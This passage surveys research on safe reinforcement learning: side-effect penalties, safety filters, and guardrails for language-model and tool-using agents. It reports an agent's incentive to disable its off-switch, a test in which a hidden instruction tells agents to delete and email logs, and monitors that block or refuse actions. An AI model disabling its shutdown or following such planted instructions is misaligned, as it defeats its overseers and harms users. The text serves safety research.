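The designer supplies a list of auxiliary goals, which may be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the agent's attainable utility (its best possible return) for goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ now, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The numerator adds up how much the action changes these attainable utilities compared with doing nothing, so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, which must be positive. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the stated reward may be.

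For example, suppose five auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Driving through a machine would reduce one of them to 0 and another to 8, a total change of 12. Dividing that by the original total of 50 and multiplying by the researchers' usual weight of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.16. The robot will drive round the machine if the detour loses less than 0.16 in reward.

Actions the agent can easily undo receive only a small penalty. With a discount factor of 0.97 and auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 per step, an irreversible action can change the value of a goal by up to 33. If the agent can get from either outcome to the other within three steps, the change is at most 2.9.

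The penalty covers gains as well as losses. An agent that expects its designers to switch it off could improve its prospects for almost every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would let it do so. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which revisits the method, adds that penalising changes in both directions helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

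The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds where an agent had to reach a goal without, for example, pushing a crate into a corner where it would get stuck. In the crate world, about five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent this, though none was about crates. This supports their guess that actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others.

The simplest version failed the off-switch test because it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and an agent that waits can still disable the switch on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.996, the prospect of staying on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits, so the numerator is only 1. A version that plans ahead corrects this by comparing what happens if the agent does nothing for several more steps.

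Measuring disruption against doing nothing can also be dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, give the example of driving a car, where the least disruptive action by this measure is to let go of the wheel. The battery robot has the same problem at distance 3 with charge 3, where waiting is fatal. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to reach the dock, for a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. A step home makes this goal worth 0.73, while waiting or stepping outwards makes it worth 0. Without the denominator, which would be zero here, the penalty is therefore 0.73 times the weight for the step home and zero for the step outwards, which strands the robot.

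### The SafeLife experiments

In 2020, researchers tested the penalty in SafeLife, a much larger world built by Wainwright and Eckersley. It is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and creates or destroys cells. Depending on the task, it earns reward for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which are easy to disrupt and don't affect the reward. At the end of a run, the side-effect score compares the green cells with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted.

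Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The penalty almost always reduced the agents' performance, and a large one made them inactive, so they never finished their tasks.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replaced this with attainable utility preservation. Their world had billions of states, too many to learn values for dozens of arbitrary goals, so they used one auxiliary goal. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen what it should represent. Over the next million steps, the agent learned to collect this reward. It then learned the real task with the penalty over the last 3.9 million steps, as the penalty's weight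 rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The comparison agent trained with PPO, the same learning method, for five million steps without a penalty. Both agents trained on sets of eight randomly generated levels, and the researchers tested them on those same levels. They usually did five training runs on each of four sets. In the table, tasks whose names begin with "append" reward building, and those that begin with "prune" reward removal. Append-spawn also contains sources that produce new cells at random.

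| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Higher | 28% |
| prune-still-easy | About the same | About 75% |
| append-still | Lower | 63% |
| append-spawn | 111% | 39% |

On append-still, which has more green cells to avoid than the easy version, both agents trained for an extra million steps. The penalised agent ended with less reward than PPO and took about 780 steps per run, compared with PPO's 472. An agent with the simple penalty for any change did less damage than the penalised agent on this task and on prune-still-easy, but earned less reward. On append-spawn, where the grid changes by itself, the agent with the simple penalty usually earned no reward.

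The results varied with the levels. In a separate experiment on append-still-easy, the standard settings gave 98 per cent of PPO's reward and just over half of its side effects, a weaker result than the first row of the table. In the same experiment, the agent became more cautious with a final penalty weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so it becomes the best choice once the penalty on every useful action outweighs the reward.

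Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the main task. Turner and colleagues answer that this may be true of optimal policies but not necessarily of learned ones. An optimal policy can't gain from a penalty, for the same reason it can't gain from a safety rule. But PPO hadn't learned the best policy on append-spawn, and the penalty helped, as the filter helped the car on the circle.

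The researchers guess that the penalty acts as *reward shaping*, an additional reward that guides an agent while it learns. This would be surprising, because designers normally need to understand a task to shape its reward well, and this penalty comes from an arbitrary auxiliary goal. The speed of learning supports their guess. On append-still-easy, PPO needed about two million steps to level off, while the penalised agent matched PPO after only 1.4 million steps of training on the real task and then overtook it.

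That suggests shaping explains the gain, but the experiments don't rule out other explanations. If shaping is the cause, the gain should shrink as the unpenalised learner gets better at finding good policies, while the penalised learner will still miss any reward that the penalty forbids. A training run also took eight hours on a graphics processor with the penalty, compared with six without it. The researchers couldn't explain why using more than two auxiliary goals worked poorly, even though more goals had reduced side effects in the grid worlds.

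### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter for a different reason: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase while crossing the room, it can't later put flowers in that vase.

Their agent therefore gets an extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could still complete other tasks:

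$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}.$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task will be to reach state $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there from its current state $s$, assuming a deterministic environment. A task that has become impossible adds nothing. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has just ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because the researchers treat $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the current task ends at each step. The number $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal.

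An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. This fails when the task itself requires something irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette loses all of that reward when it breaks the first egg, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid further damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire. The future-task reward still gives the agent credit for all the tasks that an intact kitchen makes possible.

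However, the reward also encourages the agent to interfere with events that have nothing to do with its task. In one of the test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. Some possible future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a world that will change permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. If the agent prevents the change, it can still reach either state later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent will prevent the change unless the new state is at least 100 times as likely as the old one to be the next goal.

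To remove this incentive, the researchers compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, since the start. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that both could complete it. If $s'$ is the state that the imaginary agent has reached, then in a world without chance, $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ becomes

$$\min\!\big(\gamma^{N_i(s)},\,\gamma^{N_i(s')}\big).$$

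If the agent does nothing, the person eats the sushi, so the agent earns no credit for saving it. The baseline's score on any future task is the highest any policy can get. An agent that follows the baseline gets that score, so it has no reason to depart from the baseline except to do its current task. The proof covers only deterministic worlds.

The table gives the average number of times per run that each agent interfered or caused a side effect. In the world with the box, the agent has to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner. In the coin worlds, it has to collect two or three coins, which disappear when collected, and it can get nearby boxes stuck while doing so.

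| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory with three coins, and the neural network that approximated it was less reliable. The researchers chose the largest $\beta$ at which the agent still earned full reward on its current task, or at least 90 per cent of it with the neural network. The experiments therefore show how much damage an agent can avoid in these worlds while giving up little or no reward, but not how it would behave if avoiding damage meant giving up more.

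The two methods use different baselines, and each fails in its own way. At every step, attainable utility preservation compares the agent's action with doing nothing from then on. Krakovna and colleagues object with the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop, letting in wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks in the baseline too, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Comparing with inaction since the start does create that incentive, because the vase would have survived if the agent had never opened the door.

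But Turner and colleagues had already found a problem with that comparison in their grid-world paper. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might save it, collect the reward and then destroy it, because the vase would have been destroyed without the robot. The future-task paper leaves open how to choose the baseline policy, which is hard when it isn't clear what counts as doing nothing.

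Both methods also measure options by what the agent itself could do. A robot on wheels, for instance, can leave a heavy crate at the foot of a staircase without losing any options, because it could never climb the stairs, even though the crate may block people who can. *Be Considerate* (2021) identifies this as a limitation of the earlier work and considers how the agent's actions affect others.

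## Safety filters: enforcing viability while the agent pursues its task

A safety filter replaces harmful actions before they take effect, so the agent can learn its task by any method, even trial and error, without leaving the viability kernel. A penalty only makes harmful actions less attractive, so the agent can still take them.

### How a filter decides when to step in

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter as having three parts. The *monitor* checks whether the agent could still avoid failure after its proposed action. The *fallback policy* supplies a safe action. The *intervention rule* determines which of the two actions the agent carries out.

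For the battery robot, the monitor only has to compare charge with distance. Suppose the robot is at distance 3 with charge 3 and proposes a step outwards. The step would leave it at distance 4 with charge 2, so the monitor rejects it and the filter substitutes the fallback action, a step towards the dock. At distance 2 with charge 4, the filter allows a step outwards, even though it uses up all the robot's slack.

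Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. A least-restrictive filter meets two conditions in every state of the kernel:

- $\phi(s,a)$ is viable, whatever the agent proposes.
- $\phi(s,a)=a$ whenever $a$ is viable.

A filter that always sent the robot home would be safe but not least restrictive, because it would also override viable steps. Oh and colleagues call a filter *perfect* if it is both safe and least restrictive. The definition doesn't specify which viable action replaces a rejected one.

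When a designer can't compute the kernel, the monitor has to estimate it. A *value-based* monitor uses a learned estimate of the safety value. A *rollout-based* monitor simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and approves the action if the simulated agent reaches a state known to be safe. It therefore approves only actions from which that fallback policy can recover, so a poor fallback policy makes the filter stricter than necessary. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the states in which three fallback-based designs don't intervene.

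### Why a perfect filter adds no loss of its own

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent behind a perfect filter can match the best safe policy. They assume that the agent starts inside the kernel, that the dynamics and rewards don't change over time, that the rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists and the agent uses the same one during and after training. They also prove that the agent never fails, even while learning, and that a learning method that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges behind the filter.

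To show that the best returns are equal, the proof treats the filter as part of the agent's surroundings. The agent may propose anything, and the world responds to $\phi(s,a)$ instead of $a$. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, the best the agent can do in state $s$ is

$$\max_{a}\ \Big\{\,r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

Only viable actions come out of the filter. Every viable action can come out, since the agent only has to propose it. As $a$ runs through all possible proposals, $\phi(s,a)$ therefore runs through exactly the viable actions, and the expression equals

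$$\max_{a\ \text{viable}}\ \Big\{\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the equation for the best safe policy. It has only one bounded solution when the discount factor is below 1, so the best return with the filter equals the best return under the safety rule. The result also covers nearly optimal learners. For example, if an agent's return is within 1 point of the best possible with the filter, it is also within 1 point of the best safe policy's return.

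As with the customer's bonus, the comparison is with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall. At a discount factor of 0.9, a battery robot trained with a perfect filter learns to make safe trips worth 3.11, although the one-way trip is worth 8.02.

"Safe" is also used strictly here, to mean a failure probability of exactly zero. If the robot's wheels can slip, a perfect filter therefore keeps it at the dock forever. The robot earns nothing there, but no safe policy could earn more.

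The convergence result holds only if the learning method still meets its usual conditions with the filter in place, such as trying the relevant actions often enough. It also gives no estimate of how long learning takes.

### The simulated car

Oh and colleagues took their two car tasks, Circle with its wall and Goal with its pillars, from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. They tested a rollout-based filter and a value-based filter, both built from the same learned fallback policy. The rollout-based filter approved an action only if the fallback policy could then bring the car almost to a stop within 100 simulated steps.

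They compared these with a standard learner without a filter and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected amount of rule-breaking.

| Method | Safety violations while learning the task | Final return on Goal | Final return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | Same as without a filter | Higher than all the others |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than with CPO or no filter | Same as without a filter | Same as without a filter |
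| No filter | Most on Circle, second most on Goal | – | – |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Same as without a filter, after much longer training | Same as without a filter, after much longer training |

Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The value-based one let some fatal actions through, and the rollout-based one could reject a viable action if its fallback didn't stop the car in time afterward. The results therefore suggest that an approximate filter can be good enough, at least on tasks like these. But a crash ended all further reward, even for the unfiltered car, so neither task offered a large reward for crashing. A task that did would have shown how much a filter reduces reward when the constraint is binding.

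The researchers trained the filters' fallback policy for two million steps beforehand, then compared the methods after 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The violation counts exclude any violations during those two million steps. A designer can reuse a filter for any task with the same dynamics and failure set, so the pretraining makes more sense for a robot with many jobs than for a robot with one.

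### Learning from corrected actions

Some earlier researchers had expected filters to interfere with learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found that replacing unsafe actions with safe ones generally disrupts Q-learning, a method that estimates the return of each action and chooses the one with the highest estimate. They also found that a simple change solves the problem.

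A filter that chooses the safe action closest to the agent's proposal may miss the best safe action. Suppose a car proposes driving straight through a gap that is too narrow. The smallest safe correction might be a slight left turn into a long detour, while a sharper right turn would lead to a short cut. A car trained with the filter in place can avoid the detour, because it learns how much reward each proposal brings after correction and can start proposing the right turn.

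*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best attainable return is the same whether designers treat the filter as part of the environment or build it into the policy. In practice, learners may still struggle because of *action aliasing*, the paper's term for the filter turning different proposals into the same safe action. If the sharpest safe turn is 10 degrees, the filter changes proposals of 15 and 40 degrees to 10, and both earn the same reward. A learner that proposes 40 degrees therefore gets no signal to propose a smaller turn. In one illustration with a simulated drone, the learner's proposals were still outside the safe range after 50 updates, although the best action lay inside it.

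A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction. In principle this doesn't lower the best attainable return. The best safe policy can propose its actions directly, so a perfect filter never corrects it and the penalty is always zero.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the effect of training with a safety filter. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with a highest possible return of 250. Their filter planned 20 steps ahead to check that the drone could still reach a safe state. Some drones trained with the filter on, were penalized for corrections and started each run from a state the filter could certify as safe. Others trained without a filter, in some cases with a penalty for breaking the limits. The researchers trained each version five times,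 then tested it with the filter on and off.

| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

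With the filter on, drones trained with it did slightly better than drones trained without it, but the best drones in each group were less than 4 points apart, and individual results varied by about 14. The drones trained with the filter also flew more smoothly. A controller trained without it may repeatedly issue commands that would cross a limit, and the filter's repeated corrections make the drone jerk.

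No filtered drone matched the score of 229.0 that an unfiltered one achieved. The researchers had made the permitted space 5 per cent smaller than the figure-of-eight course, so a drone couldn't both follow the whole course and obey the limits. Training with the filter on didn't remove the loss in score caused by this binding constraint.

Two of the drones trained with the filter performed very poorly when it was switched off, because they had learned to rely on its corrections. This is why Oh and colleagues' theorem covers the policy and filter only as a pair. With a larger penalty for corrections, the drone learned to earn the same return without the filter, but it still broke the safety limits.

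The clearest gain was that the drones needed less experience. Versions with filtered actions and safe starting states reached 80 per cent of their final return ten times sooner than ordinary training, and passed a return of 200 after 2.5 times fewer interactions. But with all the changes in place, each training step took about five times as long to compute. If the speed-ups are measured in steps, the filter roughly halved the computing time needed to reach the 80 per cent mark but doubled the time needed to reach a return of 200. The extra computing can still be worthwhile on a physical robot, where a crash matters more than computing time. The filtered drones broke the limits on 0.22 per cent of training steps, compared with 82.8 per cent for drones with neither a filter nor a penalty.

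The experiments also included flights with a real drone, where the highest possible return was 375. Training with the filter gave a return of 316.1, compared with 263.5 for ordinary training and 311.7 for training with a violation penalty. The penalty therefore achieved most of the filter's improvement over ordinary training, without a filter in the training loop.

All these filters need a simulator or a model of the dynamics. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) start with some recorded data and a definition of failure. They train several models of the dynamics and treat disagreement among the predictions as a sign of uncertainty. They then train a filter to avoid both failure and situations where the predictions are uncertain. The filtered agent collects new data that improves the models, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

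The researchers tested their method on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, and no run with the cart had more than one failure. A similar learner without any safety mechanism still earned more reward on both tasks. The experiments don't separate the reward lost to the safety rule itself from the reward lost because the filter is still too cautious. On the walker, the agent's performance stopped improving, and the researchers acknowledge that their method expands the known region inefficiently when there are many variables.

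### When refusing to act is unsafe

Developers of language models use *guardrails*, programs that check a model's inputs or outputs. Guardrails typically classify texts as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. A filter could change the output instead. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI system whose advice could lead to a microwave accident, and a filter that changes the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

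Blocking an action is a poor response when the agent is already in danger. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a language model that steers a car towards an obstacle at high speed. If the guardrail blocks its next command, the car keeps going and crashes. In viability terms, blocking is safe only where doing nothing is a viable action, which is not the case for the battery robot at distance 3 with charge 3.

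They therefore built a guardrail with a fallback policy. It is a version of Llama 3.2, a small language model with a billion parameters, and it reads a description of the situation in words. During training, a simulator measures a safety margin $\ell$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, after each action. The guardrail learns a safety value $Q$ for each action from the rule

$$Q(z,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s')+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Big\}.$$

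Here $z$ is the guardrail's representation of what it has read so far, $s'$ is the actual state after action $a$, and $z'$ is the guardrail's next representation. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the value of an action is roughly the worst margin that will follow if the guardrail keeps that margin as large as it can from then on. A crash several steps ahead lowers the value of the action that made it unavoidable, even if that action looked harmless. The monitor checks this value, and the fallback policy chooses the action that maximizes it.

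For the battery robot, the margin is its charge minus one. At distance 3 with charge 3, waiting leaves two units of charge, so the margin on the next step is still 1. But the robot will then run out of power before it reaches the dock. When it does, the margin will be −1, so waiting has a value of −1. A step towards the dock has a value of 0, so the guardrail would reject waiting and send the robot towards the dock.

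In the main driving test, a simulated car had to get past obstacles without leaving the road. At each step, the system in control chose left, right or straight on. To test the recovery policies alone, the researchers let them steer the whole way.

| System that steers | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on single actions, with labels from that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
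| Pandya and colleagues' guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on single actions, with a language model as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Unlike GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the guardrail was trained on this task, so the table doesn't compare their general ability. The scores date from October 2025 and don't show how newer models, or GPT-5 with more reasoning time, would do.

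The two models trained on single actions are more informative. Their feedback came from different sources, and the one that relied on a language model's assessments did far worse. Most of the difference came from having good feedback about consequences, which a simulator can provide but a judge that only reads the text can't.

The guardrail's monitor was less reliable than its fallback driving policy. The monitor correctly identified 99 per cent of the actions from which the fallback could keep the car safe, but only 56 per cent of those from which the fallback failed, so it overestimated the fallback's ability to rescue the car.

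Pandya and colleagues also used the same guardrail to protect several larger and smaller Llama models while they drove. For comparison, they trained a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, that ended the run when it detected danger. This monitor had the fewest failures but no more successful drives than the unprotected models, and a real car can't simply end the run. Adding a fallback policy barely helped because the monitor wasn't matched to it. The monitor looked only one action ahead and often raised the alarm too late for the policy to recover.

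In another test the guardrail could only advise the driver, a human played by a second language model. The filter that sees the true state gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, which it only had to put into words. Advice at moments of danger raised the share of successful drives from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. A filter can't guarantee safety if it can't enforce its corrections, even when they are right.

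The shopping test was much smaller. An agent had to get a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it came from. GPT-4o also managed seven without special training. With so few cases, the test can't show that a specially trained guardrail is better than a capable general model.

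### Filters for agents that use software tools

Work from 2026 deals with language models that call software tools, for example to change a booking or delete a file. It also shows that much depends on whether stopping is safe and on what happens after the filter blocks an action.

A perfect filter may not exist for such agents. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a guardrail that must block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one, much like the two conditions on a least-restrictive filter. If a model can produce any finite text, such a guardrail exists only when an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy.

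Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid this problem by describing the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. They calculate an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm within $k$ more steps:

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \max_{q\in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

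The set $D(s)$ contains the actions that the filter permits, and $C(s,a)$ contains the transition probabilities consistent with past logs. The upper limit on the probability of harm is 1 once harm has happened and 0 once the agent has stopped and handed over to a person. The calculation assumes that the agent chooses the worst actions in $D(s)$ and that the true probabilities are the worst in $C(s,a)$. It starts with every action permitted and forbids them one at a time until the limit is low enough.

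The agent's own policy doesn't appear in the formula, so developers can replace the language model without recalculating anything. The logs don't need to contain any accidents, because the method treats an action missing from them as dangerous if it could lead to harm. A simpler filter that relied only on what the same logs recorded permitted every action and certified zero risk, but a hostile agent caused harm every time with that filter in place.

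Baheri and Wei assume that stopping is always possible and safe unless harm has already happened. A filter that permits only stopping therefore always passes their test, though they call such a filter "safe and useless". The assumption is reasonable for an agent that edits files, but it does not hold for Pandya and colleagues' speeding car.

One test of the filter used a task in which an agent had to get confirmation before changing an important file. Some runs included a hidden instruction to delete the logs and email them to an outsider. A scripted agent made 150 runs with the filter, and three small Qwen language models each made 150 at each of two settings. None of these 1,050 runs ended in harm. Without the filter, one of the agents caused harm in 84.7 per cent of its runs.

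When the filter blocked a call, it let the model try again, and stopped the run only after four refusals in a row. This raised one model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. That model tended to skip the confirmation, but went back to get it after a refusal. The largest model succeeded just as often with the filter as without it, and at one setting the filter blocked only the 39 deletions that the hidden instruction had prompted. The smallest model never succeeded at its more predictable setting because it kept proposing the same forbidden call.

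The guarantee depends on the yes-or-no facts capturing everything in the past that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected the omission. But passing such a test doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

It may also help to tell the agent why the filter blocked it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) checked every tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tested five Qwen models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. The models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guardrail and none with it.

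| Guardrail | Tasks completed | Blocked calls | Denied actions later carried out properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | – | – |
| Refuses without explanation | 68.9% | 983 | 5.5% |
| Refuses and gives the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | 719 | 9.1% |

Unexplained refusals reduced task success significantly. With explanations, task success fell by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance, though the guardrail may still have lowered it. The difference in task success between the two kinds of refusal could also be due to chance. The models recovered more often when refusals were explained, but even then they left more than 90% of denied actions undone, in many cases because the action should never have happened.

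Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a corrected version of a denied call, which is closer to what a fallback policy does. Among 252 calls that failed because of a wrong detail, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, the search found a provably permitted alternative for 88, typically in two milliseconds. It ran after the conversations had ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether customers would have been better served.

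Refusals can even prevent a return to safety. *SiLR* (2026) describes this problem for agents that use tools to repair a system already outside its limits. A guardrail that approves only calls that bring everything back within limits at once rejects the first step of any multi-step repair. *SiLR* instead simulates each call and compares the individual violations before and after it, so that a partial repair can go ahead.

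## Where safety and performance part

A perfect filter reduces an agent's performance no more than the safety rule itself does. But designers seldom know the exact viability kernel, so they have to estimate it. They also have to choose the failure set and decide how much risk to accept. Each of these steps can reduce performance, even where the best policy is a safe one. Competition can also put safe agents at a disadvantage if less careful rivals grow faster.

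### One safe dose for every patient

Anaesthetists use propofol to make patients unconscious before an operation. Propofol also lowers blood pressure, and the same dose lowers it much further in some patients than in others. In *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018) designed a safety system for machines that set the infusion rate automatically. The machine aims for 50 on an index of how deeply the patient is anaesthetised, where the recommended range is 40 to 60. The safety system overrides the machine if the patient's blood pressure might otherwise fall too far.

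The viability kernel here contains the states from which some infusion rate keeps the patient's blood pressure and drug concentrations within their limits. Every patient has a different kernel, and the current patient's kernel is unknown. A system that must guarantee safety for every patient it might treat can use only the states that all the kernels share. The possibility of one very sensitive patient therefore restricts the dose for everyone.

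The researchers simulated nine patients, using models fitted to data from real patients at high risk of low blood pressure. They first gave the safety system each patient's own model. The machine could anaesthetise all nine patients when the system had to keep the fall in blood pressure below 50 per cent, but not when the limit was 30 or 40 per cent. Better knowledge of the patients would not have helped, because the stricter limits conflicted with the task.

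In the next test, the limit stayed at 50 per cent, but the system was told only that the patient was one of the nine. It kept everyone's blood pressure within the limit, but most patients never became adequately anaesthetised. The same limit had caused no such problem when the system was told which patient it was treating, so the failure came entirely from uncertainty about the patient.

To remedy this, the system compared the patient's measured blood pressure with each model's prediction during the infusion and discarded any model that was off by more than 17 percentage points. It then recalculated the common kernel from the remaining models. In the simulation, all nine patients then reached the recommended range, and the system was about as permissive as when it knew each patient's model. In recordings from real patients, the first few minutes of data were enough to rule out the most unusual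 models.

The simulated patient always matched one of the nine models, and the threshold was wide enough that the system could never discard the correct one. A real patient may match none of them, in which case the guarantee fails. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues, 2026) still lists variation between patients among the open problems of automated anaesthesia.

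The battery robot shows why ruling out models need not add risk. Suppose the ground is either firm, so that each step uses one unit of charge, or soft, so that each step uses two. A robot that must allow for soft ground at every step can go no farther than distance 1, where there is no reward. But the first step from the dock is safe on either kind of ground, and the battery gauge then shows which kind it is. If four units are left, the ground is soft and the robot goes home. If five are left, the ground is firm, and the robot can safely continue to distance 3 and collect the full reward available on firm ground.

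A designer can also underestimate the kernel by judging safety from what one policy can do. In the remedy Yang and colleagues describe, the designer looks for a better policy inside the region where the first one is safe, works out where the new policy is safe, and repeats. If each new policy is well chosen, the region grows until it matches the kernel.

### What an agent has to try

The robot on unknown ground was lucky that its first step was both safe and informative. Other agents may have to make mistakes to find out where the kernel ends. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani and colleagues call the fatal actions that a constraint must exclude for a given controller the *critical set*. If the controller proposes $\pi(s)$ and the closest viable action is $a^*(s)$, the critical set contains the fatal actions that are at least as close to the proposal:

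$$Q_{\text{crit}}=\{(s,a):\ s\in\mathcal V,\ a\text{ is not viable},\ |a-\pi(s)|\le|a^*(s)-\pi(s)|\}.$$

A constraint may wrongly permit other fatal actions, because the controller will never choose them as long as $a^*(s)$ is permitted.

For example, suppose the battery robot prefers moving outwards to waiting, and waiting to going home. At distance 3 with charge 3, moving outwards and waiting are both critical, because both are fatal and the robot prefers them to going home, the only viable action. At distance 2 with charge 3, only moving outwards is critical. A robot that always prefers to go home has no critical actions and needs no constraint.

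The agent therefore has to learn about exactly the fatal actions it is inclined to take. Without a model of the dynamics, it can learn that an action is fatal only by taking it or by generalising from similar actions. The simulated hovercraft described earlier did both, and its last failure came in the 15th of 20 runs. In reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, and Massiani and colleagues point out that the critical set changes with it. The agent may become inclined to take new fatal actions late in its training.

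An agent that is only allowed to take actions it can prove safe might never learn enough to perform well. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study a learner that chooses one action per round and must always obey a constraint it doesn't know. The learner starts with a set of actions it knows are safe, and after each action it receives a noisy measurement of the constraint's value for that action.

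Suppose that even exact measurements of all these actions would not prove any other action safe. If the best of them is worse than the best safe action overall by an amount $c$, a learner that always obeys the constraint loses at least $c$ in every round. Its total loss, or *regret*, after $T$ rounds is therefore

$$\text{Regret}_T\ \ge\ c\,T.$$

In the paper's example, an action is a list of numbers, and it is safe if a weighted sum of those numbers is not positive. The learner doesn't know the weights, and the only action it knows to be safe is the one with all zeros. Its sum is zero whatever the weights are, so taking it reveals nothing about them, and the learner repeats it forever.

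A slightly larger starting set can solve the problem. In another version, the sum is allowed to reach a positive limit, and all sufficiently small actions are known to be safe. The learner can use these actions to estimate the weights. Its total loss then grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The learner can also do well from any starting set if it is allowed some violations and their average size shrinks towards zero. It then chooses from all the actions that might be safe and learns from the ones that aren't. However, Sridharan and Yoo's model assumes that what happens in one round doesn't affect the next. A heating system can overshoot its target temperature a few times while it learns, but a robot may not be able to try again after falling down a stairwell.

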